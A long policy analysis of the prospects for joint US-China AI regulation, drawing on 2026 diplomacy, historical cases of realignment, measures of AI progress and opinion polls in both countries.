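China has generally wanted the United Nations to play a central role, while the Trump administration distrusts international bodies. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This makes bilateral talks the more promising route for now, although Cai argues that a few powerful countries should not set the rules without the developing world.

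### Unofficial dialogues and joint research

Chinese and American experts continued to meet even when their governments did not. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It continued after the pandemic, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the trade conflict. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their governments have not yet publicly discussed anything as specific.

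Joint research by Chinese and American scholars on AI governance also grew while official cooperation on policy was breaking down. Some of this growth may be due to the field's rapid expansion in both countries. But the growth shows that scholars can keep working together during a political rupture if the work isn't secret and both governments allow it.

These contacts may have influenced the official agenda. Before the Beijing summit, Xiao called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrower projects, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November, Bessent's plan included both. American experts were recommending the same things, so it is hard to say whose advice mattered. Scholars who write publicly in China also seldom propose anything far from what officials are willing to consider.

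### Why warmer relations brought no limits

Neither government has asked the other to limit its frontier models. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed watching. China also rejected calls for a slowdown. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents while speeding up their development, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

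Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to stop. His estimate has held up so far, since the two governments added only an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen. His reasoning is also the best argument in this record that political alignment has to come before joint regulation, because a lead would be less valuable in a less competitive relationship.

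The problem with this argument is that the same administration also rejects binding rules with its European allies, which it has no need to outcompete. Trump appears to object both to losing ground to China and to regulation in general, and only the first objection would fade if the two countries became friends.

A rule that doesn't affect which country leads in AI would help distinguish between these explanations. For instance, both governments could require companies to test whether new models can help build biological weapons, and tell each other which results they consider alarming. If Washington rejected even that, rivalry with China would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

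## How fast relations between states change, compared with AI

Leaders can change their tone within weeks, as Trump and Xi did around their 2026 summits, but states usually take years to build or undo alliances, tariffs and export controls. Whether the United States and China have time to regulate AI together depends largely on which of these kinds of change they need first.

### Scoring a relationship

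Researchers who measure political relations often collect events and score them on the Goldstein scale, which assigns each type of event a standard score from −10 for the most hostile acts, such as a military assault, to +10 for the most cooperative. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, had an AI model search the web for the major political events between each pair of UN members from 1950 to 2024. The model recorded seven events between the United States and China in 2024.

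| Event in 2024 | Score |
|---|---|
| Defense ministers meet in Singapore | +4.5 |
| Talks on military incidents at sea resume | +4.0 |
| Secretary of State Blinken visits China | +3.0 |
| US raises tariffs on $18 billion of Chinese goods | −6.5 |
| US sanctions Chinese firms for supplying Russia's arms industry | −7.0 |
| US adds 42 Chinese firms to a trade blacklist | −7.0 |
| China holds large military drills around Taiwan | −8.0 |

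The average is −2.4. The list omits the Geneva talks on AI and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which also date from 2024. A measure of this kind can therefore miss the lowest levels of joint AI regulation.

Fan and colleagues divide each year's average by 10 and blend it with earlier years. If the number of events stays steady, their formula amounts to

new score = 0.7 × last year's score + 0.3 × this year's average.

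If two countries reconciled overnight and their yearly average jumped from −0.3 to +0.3, their score would not reach zero until the second year, and after three years it would have made about two-thirds of the change. Some of the slowness in such a series therefore comes from the formula. Fan and colleagues defend blending earlier years into the score because, they argue, major incidents shape a relationship for years.

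Even with this smoothing, the scores move a lot. Since 2010, about 17 percent of country pairs have improved by more than 0.05 in a given year, and 23 percent have worsened by more than that. Part of this movement is an artifact, because a score drifts toward zero when the model records no events. But Goertz and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of relationships change category in a year. Two states can apparently remain rivals through many good and bad years.

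A team at Peking University has built a much larger series for this one relationship. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains 1,772,126 events between January 1979 and April 2026, drawn from a project that automatically monitors the world's news. The PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Timeline* plots American acts toward China separately from Chinese acts toward the United States, and words separately from deeds, so readers can check whether a friendly month consisted of anything besides speeches. But coverage is continuous only from 2013, so a comparison with the 1980s is shaky, and the number of events also depends on how much attention journalists give the relationship.

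Votes in the UN General Assembly are a poor guide to how two countries get along, though they are a popular alternative because every country votes on the same resolutions. Rivals such as India and Pakistan, or Greece and Turkey, vote alike. After the 1960s, the correlation between voting distance and the event scores of Fan and colleagues averages only 0.06. For the United States and China, the voting measure barely registers the deterioration in relations after 2018.

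Other researchers keep lists of alliances and rivalries. These lists work better for questions about commitment, since a state has either signed a treaty or not, but they miss most of what happens between alliance and rivalry. They can also be badly out of date. China and the Soviet Union signed a 30-year alliance in 1950, so they were still formally allies when their soldiers killed each other on the border in 1969.

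### When the rivalry hardened

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, a text analysis from August 2026, tries to identify the month when US-China relations turned hostile. It used Google's Gemini model to classify how each country described the other in more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025, producing a daily record. It finds that American language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018, when Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese language followed in May 2019, when trade talks broke down and the United States blacklisted the telecommunications company Huawei.

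The researchers then tested what predicted Chinese hostility and found that earlier confrontational statements by the United States did, but Beijing's statements about its own national pride, power or interests did not. If this reflects cause and effect, Washington could soften Beijing's posture by softening its own, at least to some extent. But both governments may have been reacting to the same trade dispute, with Washington speaking first. The test also covers a period in which relations mostly got worse, and Beijing may not respond to conciliation in kind as it does to hostility.

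American policy changed soon after the language did. By that autumn, the United States had imposed tariffs on billions of dollars of Chinese imports, excluded China from a large naval exercise and tightened its reviews of foreign investment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). In October 2018, Vice President Pence set out an openly adversarial policy in a speech.

March 2018 may be too late a date, however. In *The China Backlash*, Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026) measured how positively American sources wrote about China, and found that the tone of presidential documents had been falling since the early 2000s. Congress, newspapers and think tanks had already been negative for decades, so presidents were moving toward a view that was common elsewhere. The study found no evidence that presidents had much influence on the tone of the rest of the country.

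The two studies are compatible, because relations can worsen gradually and then break suddenly, and the Gemini analysis also found that American uncertainty about China's intentions had been declining for years. But they have different implications for how fast relations could improve. If one administration caused the turn in 2018, another could reverse it about as fast. If the hostility spread upward from Congress and the press, a friendly president could change the official tone quickly, but the country would remain hostile. However, Lin and Ralston (2026) found only weak evidence for the supposed American consensus that China is a threat, so a president who wanted better relations might meet less resistance than the speeches in Congress suggest.

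### How long realignment has taken

The clearest cases of realignment took between 2 and 30 years. The dates for Britain, Argentina and Norway come from the American political scientist Charles Kupchan, as given by Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*.

| Countries | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | Joint victory over Germany, 1945 | Truman's promise to help states resist communism, 1947 | 2 |
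| United States and China | First contacts, 1971 | Diplomatic relations, 1979 | 8 |
| United States and West Germany | Surrender and occupation, 1945 | NATO membership, 1955 | 10 |
| United States and Britain | Dispute over Venezuela's border, 1895 | Reconciliation, 1906 | 11 |
| China and Soviet Union | Alliance, 1950 | Border fighting, 1969 | 19 |
| Argentina and Brazil | First steps, 1979 | Reconciliation, 1998 | 19 |
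| Norway and Sweden | End of their union, 1905 | Reconciliation, 1935 | 30 |

The fastest change in the table was the worsening of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They had fought on the same side for almost four years, but had little reason to remain allies once Germany was defeated. The Sino-Soviet alliance lasted longer, though it had mostly failed by 1960, nine years before the border clashes of 1969.

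West Germany went from defeated enemy to ally in ten years, which makes it the most encouraging case, but it is also the least useful. The victors had occupied it, removed its government and helped build a new one, which nobody proposes for China or the United States, and they wanted its soldiers against the Soviet Union. *How Enemies Become Friends* (Kupchan, 2010) leaves out such cases as somewhat "artificial". The quickest peaceful reconciliation in the table, between Britain and the United States, took 11 years, so a ten-year reconciliation would be fast by historical standards.

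The rapprochement between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over Venezuela fell well short of an alliance. Britain gave way in Latin America and reduced its naval presence there because it faced growing rivals elsewhere, Germany above all. The two countries later fought on the same side in two world wars, but their first peacetime alliance was the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, more than half a century after the quarrel. If joint AI regulation required a relationship like the one between NATO members, that half-century would be the more relevant timescale.

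China and the United States have already realigned once. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972, less than a year after the first contacts. Exchanging ambassadors took seven more years, largely because Washington first had to break off formal relations with Taiwan and give notice on their defense treaty. The opening happened quickly because both countries feared the Soviet Union, which had just fought China on the border. Loss of control over AI could have a similar effect if both governments came to fear it as much, but so far neither has treated it as a threat on that scale.

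Big changes in relations between countries are rare. Fewer than 1 percent of relationships change category in a year, which means fewer than 3 percent do in three years and fewer than 10 percent in ten. These odds are too pessimistic for a pair that is actively trying to improve relations, since most pairs have little to do with each other and no reason to change. But the history of the United States and China isn't much more encouraging. On the same scale, they were severe rivals for 23 years and then lesser rivals for at least 43. Alliances tend to be shorter. Kupchan notes that most dissolve well before their members develop a lasting peace, so signing one would not quickly make the two countries friends.

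### Changes of tone and changes of commitment

In 2025 the United States and China had triple-digit tariffs on each other, and a year later their presidents were praising each other. Trump's repeated use of the terms "G2" and "grand bargain" set off speculation about a wider deal, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Judged only by what leaders say, relations can recover within a year.

Commitments have changed much less. Ng and Bondi note in *Getting Tough on China* that President Biden kept the tariffs Trump had imposed on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and that his administration increased military support for Taiwan. The technology restrictions have also outlasted changes of president. A scholar writing for Fudan University in Shanghai describes how they spread from chips to equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. Washington has relaxed them slightly in Trump's second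 term by approving some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under strict conditions, though the scholar sees no relaxation.

Trade is one example of how slowly political change affects what people do. Fan and colleagues find that when relations between two countries improve, their trade grows for several years before the effect peaks. Even a temporary improvement raises trade for five to seven years, so the effect can outlast the improvement itself. The same pattern appears after unexpected changes of leader, which suggests that a single person can start it.

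Commitments also hold when relations are hostile. NATO's members reaffirmed their defense promise while the United States was threatening to take Greenland from Denmark. American export controls on AI stay in place during a friendly summit because such policies change slowly. For the same reason, an AI inspection agreement could survive a quarrel between the United States and China, provided that the two governments sign it while they are on speaking terms.

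Talks and an incident channel need only a change of tone, and the United States and China agreed on both within months of the Beijing summit. A verified limit is a new commitment, but negotiators can add a commitment on one subject much faster than two countries can revise everything else they have promised, built or banned. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I in two and a half years without changing their alliances or ending their rivalry.

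### Restraint before trust

People who want alignment first usually assume that states must trust each other before they can restrain themselves together. Kupchan reverses the order. He studied about twenty cases, from the Iroquois Confederation to Southeast Asia, and concluded that former enemies go through four phases:

1. **Unilateral accommodation.** One state has more threats than it can handle, so it makes a concession to one of its adversaries. If the other side responds in kind, both begin to hope that they are dealing with a possible partner.
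2. **Reciprocal restraint.** Concessions become routine, and each side gains confidence that the other wants to avoid rivalry.
3. **Societal integration.** Businesses, officials and ordinary people deal with each other more and more. Only at this stage does Kupchan speak of trust.
4. **New narratives.** Politicians and writers begin to describe the two countries as friends, until the public takes peace for granted.

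The opening concession has to be unambiguous and give up something valuable, and it should preferably be hard to reverse, because a state that planned to attack would be unwilling to make it. Kupchan mentions withdrawing troops from a disputed area or giving up a territorial claim. The stronger side usually goes first because a misjudgment would harm it less and its concession looks like a choice, whereas a weaker state's might look like surrender.

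Trade comes late in this sequence. According to American Diplomacy's 2011 review of *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan finds that political accommodation almost always precedes deeper economic ties. Recent US-China history fits this, since decades of growing trade did not prevent the break of 2018. Kupchan also argues that the two states don't both have to be democracies, which matters here because China isn't one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Enemies Into Friends* stresses this point.

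If Kupchan is right, joint AI regulation could be part of the second phase, reciprocal restraint. Two governments could exchange test results, then accept inspectors, then keep a limit for several years, and this restraint might improve their relations. Something like this happened in 1963, when the nuclear test ban raised hopes of a new era between the United States and the Soviet Union. If governments waited to trust each other before regulating AI, they would then be delaying one of the things that builds that trust.

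Kupchan's criteria also help to judge possible first moves. A pause in training is a weak signal, because a company can resume the next day. Publishing a safety method is irreversible, but the publisher gives up little. Letting Chinese inspectors into a commercial data center would be more convincing because Washington could not take back what they had seen, but security officials would object for the same reason.

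Reviewers have raised serious objections to the theory. In the roundtable introduced by Taliaferro, the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that "strategic necessity", the supposed trigger, covers almost any reason for wanting peace, so the theory comes close to saying only that states make friends when it is in their interest. She also doubts that a shared identity mattered much in the Anglo-American case, where Britain's relative decline seems to explain most of what happened. Another reviewer, Greg Anderson, finds no explanation of how a leader can tell when the time is right for a concession.

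Two of the reviewers dispute the Western European case, in which France and Germany reconciled after 1945. They think American money, troops and security guarantees made the reconciliation possible. No outside power could do the same for the United States and China.

Kupchan argues that lasting peace requires compatible social orders and some cultural common ground, and he expects rapprochement between the United States and China to be harder and less complete than it was between the United States and Britain. One reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, replies that the Concert of Europe, which Kupchan counts as a success, had neither. If Gunitsky is right, Kupchan's theory is less reliable, but the outlook for the United States and China is slightly better.

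The détente of the 1970s gives less support to the hope that regulation will produce political alignment. After years of agreed restraint, the United States and the Soviet Union were bitterly hostile again by 1980. Yet several of their agreements kept working, which is what matters if the purpose is to control a technology. The United States and China could likewise have rules on AI without ever becoming politically aligned.

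### The pace of AI

One widely used measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the following estimates, which cover almost three years of progress.

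| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The final estimate in that period is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are hard enough. AI reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure in less time than the United States and the Soviet Union took to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

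AI progress has probably sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.5 months, but forecasts that it will slow again. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before.

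AI now does part of the research that improves AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

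Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple calculation based on one forecaster's estimates. He or she thinks AI already makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so AI would reach the milestone in spring 2028. If each doubling took 10 months, the date would be early 2030. Another forecaster, who allows more for unknown problems, puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent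 by January 2035.

Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months. Forecasts that change this quickly are a poor basis for a diplomatic timetable. The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown governments might impose.

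Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that real work is messier, and that the length of real work tasks AI can reliably do is growing much more slowly than the METR trend implies. METR also warns that AI agents do worse on messy tasks. This is a good reason to include a slower pace of AI progress in any comparison, though Naam still calls current capabilities impressive.

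### Three years and ten years

Suppose the United States and China need three years for a solid détente, or ten for a full reconciliation. The table shows what AI's time horizon would be at the end of each period if it starts at 16 hours, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The slowest pace in the table is half the average for 2019 to 2025.

| Time to double | After a détente of 3 years | After a reconciliation of 10 years |
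|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 95 hours, over 2 weeks of work | 6,100 hours, 3 years of work |
| 7 months | 565 hours, over 3 months of work | 2.3 million hours, over 1,100 years of work |
| 3.5 months | 20,000 hours, 10 years of work | Too large to mean anything |

The ten-year figures are extrapolations, not forecasts. METR's estimates go back only to 2019, so nobody has watched this trend for ten years, and no one knows what a task of 1,100 years would be. The figures do show that reconciling first and regulating afterwards means regulating a technology about which almost nothing is predictable today. The technology remains somewhat recognizable only at the slowest pace. Even the more cautious forecaster gives the automated coder an 80 percent chance of arriving well before the ten years are up.

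If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 7 months, then over a three-year détente it would go from tasks of two working days to tasks of three months. That change would be enormous but smaller than the one since GPT-4, and governments that began with rules for today's models could still adapt those rules. If task length doubles every 3.5 months, even three years might be too long for a first agreement.

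AI also spreads quickly. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, though it suspects the true gap is larger. If the lag stays close to that estimate, each country will match what the other could do at the start of a détente long before the détente is complete. Limits on existing capabilities would come too late, so the two governments would have to agree on limits for models that neither has built yet.

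The order of the steps may matter as much as their length. Suppose the two countries spend three years on détente and then begin talks that take as long as SALT I did. They would have rules after five and a half years. If AI's time horizon doubles every 7 months, it would grow almost 700-fold in that time. If they negotiated during the détente, they could have the same rules after three years, when the time horizon would have grown 35-fold.

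## Opinion polls and survey experiments in both countries

If the United States and China negotiate AI rules during a détente, before a full reconciliation, both publics will have to accept an agreement with a country they still distrust. Polls suggest that they might. Most Chinese regard the United States as a threat and few Americans regard China as a friend, but majorities in both countries see room for cooperation. The size of these majorities depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

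### How each public sees the other

AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 1,133 American adults from February 19 to 23, 2026. It asked 544 of them to describe the United States' relationships with China, Russia and Denmark, and the other 589 to describe its relationship with Britain.

| Country | Close ally | Friendly, but not a close ally | Not friendly, but not an enemy | Enemy |
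|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5% | 18% | 44% | 31% |
| Russia | 3% | 18% | 35% | 41% |
| Denmark | 31% | 42% | 24% | 1% |
| Britain | 56% | 31% | 10% | 2% |

Americans' most common answer about China is close to what political scientists mean by rivalry. The share choosing it had hardly changed since March 2025, when it was 46 percent. An AI agreement would be a very long way off if it required Americans to think of China as an ally. But the United States can keep a treaty with a country that most Americans don't call a close ally. Only 31 percent say this of Denmark, which has been in NATO with the United States since 1949.

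Americans felt somewhat warmer toward China in July 2026 than in August 2024. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey from July 10–21, 2026, in which Americans gave China an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, up from 26 in August 2024. When they had to choose, 57 percent favored "friendly cooperation and engagement" and 40 percent preferred to limit the growth of China's power. The 40 percent who preferred limits could still matter, because a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

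*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Asked whether the United States threatens China's national security, 73 percent agreed and 14 percent disagreed. Yet 71 percent thought the two countries had common interests in global security, and 68 percent thought so of technological innovation. Only 29 percent thought so of education, which diplomats usually consider a safe subject. The survey didn't ask about AI rules, and people who see common interests with the United States might still reject foreign inspectors.

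In a pilot survey of 1,428 people the previous summer, only 61 percent had called the United States a threat. The share rose even though nearly all of the later survey took place after the trade truce of October 30, so a truce between leaders doesn't seem to improve public feeling quickly.

The Chinese public also seemed less worried about AI than about the United States. For the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University asked 2,000 people in July and September 2025 how much various problems threatened China. About 60 percent rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or very high threat, and 30 percent said the same of uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. In a Politico poll from September 2026, reported by the political blogger Goddard in *China Fears Drive Polarization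 On AI Regulations* (2026), 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The two questions are too different to compare directly, and the Chinese survey predates the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, but fear of AI can bring rivals together only if both sides feel it.

### What Americans would give up for safety

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered American voters on April 3–7, 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. The article gives no percentages, so the majority may be narrow.

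Other polls appear to contradict this finding. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 adults rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, and 72 percent gave it at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on June 22–28, 2026, in which 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important.

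RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent are closer than they look, because RAND counted everyone above the middle of its scale, including people who cared only mildly. If Pew had also counted those who answered "somewhat", it would have reported 77 percent. If RAND had counted only ratings of 8 or more, it would have reported about 56 percent.

The conflict with Change Research has another cause. RAND and Pew asked about leadership by itself, so respondents could call it important without giving anything up, while Change Research asked what voters would sacrifice for it. Gallup asked the same people both kinds of question in 2025, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent, a figure quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more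 slowly. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Politicians could therefore quote the poll accurately to argue for either racing or regulation.

Asking about both goals on the same scale is fairer. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

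Support for AI safety falls when pollsters spell out its possible drawbacks. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But in the Politico poll that Goddard describes, people were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from that spring, asked Trump voters whether they preferred safe, well-regulated AI even if China developed faster, or beating China with fewer safeguards. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement split evenly, with 42 percent on each side, while 54 percent of his other voters chose safety.

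Support for a policy can depend on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 about banning a local data center. When the alternative was a data center without AI-specific rules, 57 percent supported the ban. Only 38 percent supported the same ban when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards.

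Another problem with asking Americans whether they would give up the lead in AI is that some who say yes may believe the United States has already lost it. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, while only 12 percent thought the United States was.

All of these trade-offs assume that the United States regulates and China doesn't. A joint agreement would restrain both, so voters would have less to give up. YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters on September 10–14, 2026, for the nuclear security nonprofit NTI and for ReThink Media. According to 余, in *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作*, 85 percent preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as soon as possible. Eighty-two percent supported common US-China safety rules to reduce the chance of people using new technology to create dangerous pathogens.

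A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18 found much less support for cooperation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred independence. The question did not mention China. The most likely reason for the gap is that NTI's pollsters offered a choice between cooperation and a hasty race, while Fox offered a choice between cooperation and independence, which many Americans value. A president planning to defend an agreement at home should probably prepare for an argument over independence.

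Republicans may be easier to persuade if the agreement looks like an American victory. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by another advocacy group, surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. Seventy-seven percent supported an AI agreement with China after reading that Trump could meet Chinese negotiators and "force them to agree to American rules". This wording is so loaded that the result is weak evidence of support for an agreement in which both sides make concessions.

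In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans for the think tank American Compass in early May, 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation with China, while 12 percent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies. Even among "China hawks", who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports to China, 55 percent wanted such a deal. But Americans overwhelmingly opposed selling China the most advanced chips. Voters might therefore accept an AI agreement with China but reject one that required the US to sell it those chips.

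### Experiments with imaginary agreements

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers must come from the wording.

One such experiment tested whether support for a climate treaty depends on whether the rival country signs. The researchers asked American and Chinese college students and other adults whether their country should sign a treaty committing it to cut emissions. Some were told that the other country would sign, some that it would not, and some were told neither. News of a refusal lowered average support in both countries. News that China would sign raised support among American adults but not among students. Among Chinese respondents, average support fell slightly when they learned that the United States would sign, though this may have been chance.

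Both publics thus tend to support restraint only if they expect the other country to hold back too. A refusal by the other country would probably have a stronger effect for AI than for pollution, because continuing to pollute doesn't give a country a decisive military advantage, while continuing to develop AI could. The results also suggest that a Chinese signature would help an American president win support, while an American signature might do little for Xi.

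Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested which features make an AI agreement popular. Between June and August 2024, they showed pairs of proposals to 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India. The proposals varied at random in four ways:

- The number of participating countries ranged from 40 to 160.
- The authors were the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.
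- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The subject was a particular problem, such as autonomous weapons or the use of personal data, or AI risk in general.

People in all six countries preferred the UN as the author. Across the whole sample, they also favored wide participation and at least some enforcement. The study's slides have no table of effect sizes, but the charts for both the United States and China are marked from 45 to 55 percent, where 50 percent means people chose proposals with a given feature half the time. The features therefore seem to have shifted choices by around ten percentage points at most, so an unpopular author would not be enough to make an agreement fail.

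A two-country deal would lack both the wide participation and the UN authorship that people preferred. However, the experiment did not include a proposal written jointly by the United States and China. Americans who dislike a proposal written by China might well accept one that American negotiators helped write.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment in December 2025 and do report effect sizes. Their 14,239 respondents in seven countries included 2,012 Americans and 2,036 Chinese. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Overall, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They also preferred international to national rules, but that difference was only about a quarter as large.

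Neither American nor Chinese respondents shared the preference for international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Chinese preference for safety was also weak enough that it could have been due to chance. But across the seven countries, people rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so a preference for national rules needn't mean opposition to international ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, the subject of the unwritten understanding that Trump's treasury secretary described after the Shenzhen meeting.

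Distrust of the rival government is an obstacle to joint regulation. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and China and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the other country's least, with the European Union, research institutes and technology firms in between. This favors neutral inspectors over teams sent by the rival. Li also found that supporters of international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of institutions, including the rival government.

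Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans to separate fear of AI from fear of China. They asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but more than half of those who chose a specific arrangement picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Each extra point on a ten-point scale for the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government, with no significant change for multinational partnerships. These are correlations, but they suggest that growing alarm about AI would help an international agreement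 more than growing alarm about China would. Many respondents may also have taken "multinational" to mean a partnership with allies rather than with China.

### Leaders and censorship

Polls record what people think before anyone has campaigned for or against a real agreement. Few voters follow arms control or AI policy closely, and many take their lead from politicians they trust. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked samples of 1,000 registered voters whether China was an enemy or an ally. The share who said "enemy" fell from 61 percent in March 2026 to 47 percent on May 11–12, just before Trump's visit to Beijing, and was 45 percent a week later. Trump's friendlier tone may have caused some of this, but most of the fall came before the summit. The last poll also left out "neither" as an answer, so it isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

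Trump's most loyal supporters were the least willing to follow him on China. In the Chicago Council survey, two months after the visit, 63 percent of MAGA Republicans still wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans favored cooperation. A president may find it easier to win approval for a particular deal than to change supporters' views of China. If so, a president could build more support for a deal than current attitudes suggest, but opponents would look for allies among those who want to limit China's power.

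Leaders have far more control over public opinion in China, where the government censors the news and people may hesitate to contradict the government. Researchers can test for guarded answers with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Zeller and colleagues, who worked with a Chinese survey company, describe no such test. Respondents risk little by saying that the United States is a threat or that the two countries have common interests, since Beijing officially says both. Neither figure therefore reliably measures private opinion.

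The Tsinghua researchers included an experiment on how news affects views of the United States. People who first read negative reports about US-China trade rated the United States 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 for those who read nothing, 48 for those who read positive reports, and 50 for those who read neutral ones. The researchers measured the effect right after the reading, so it may not last. But a government that controls what its citizens read every day could probably prepare them for an agreement or turn them against one.

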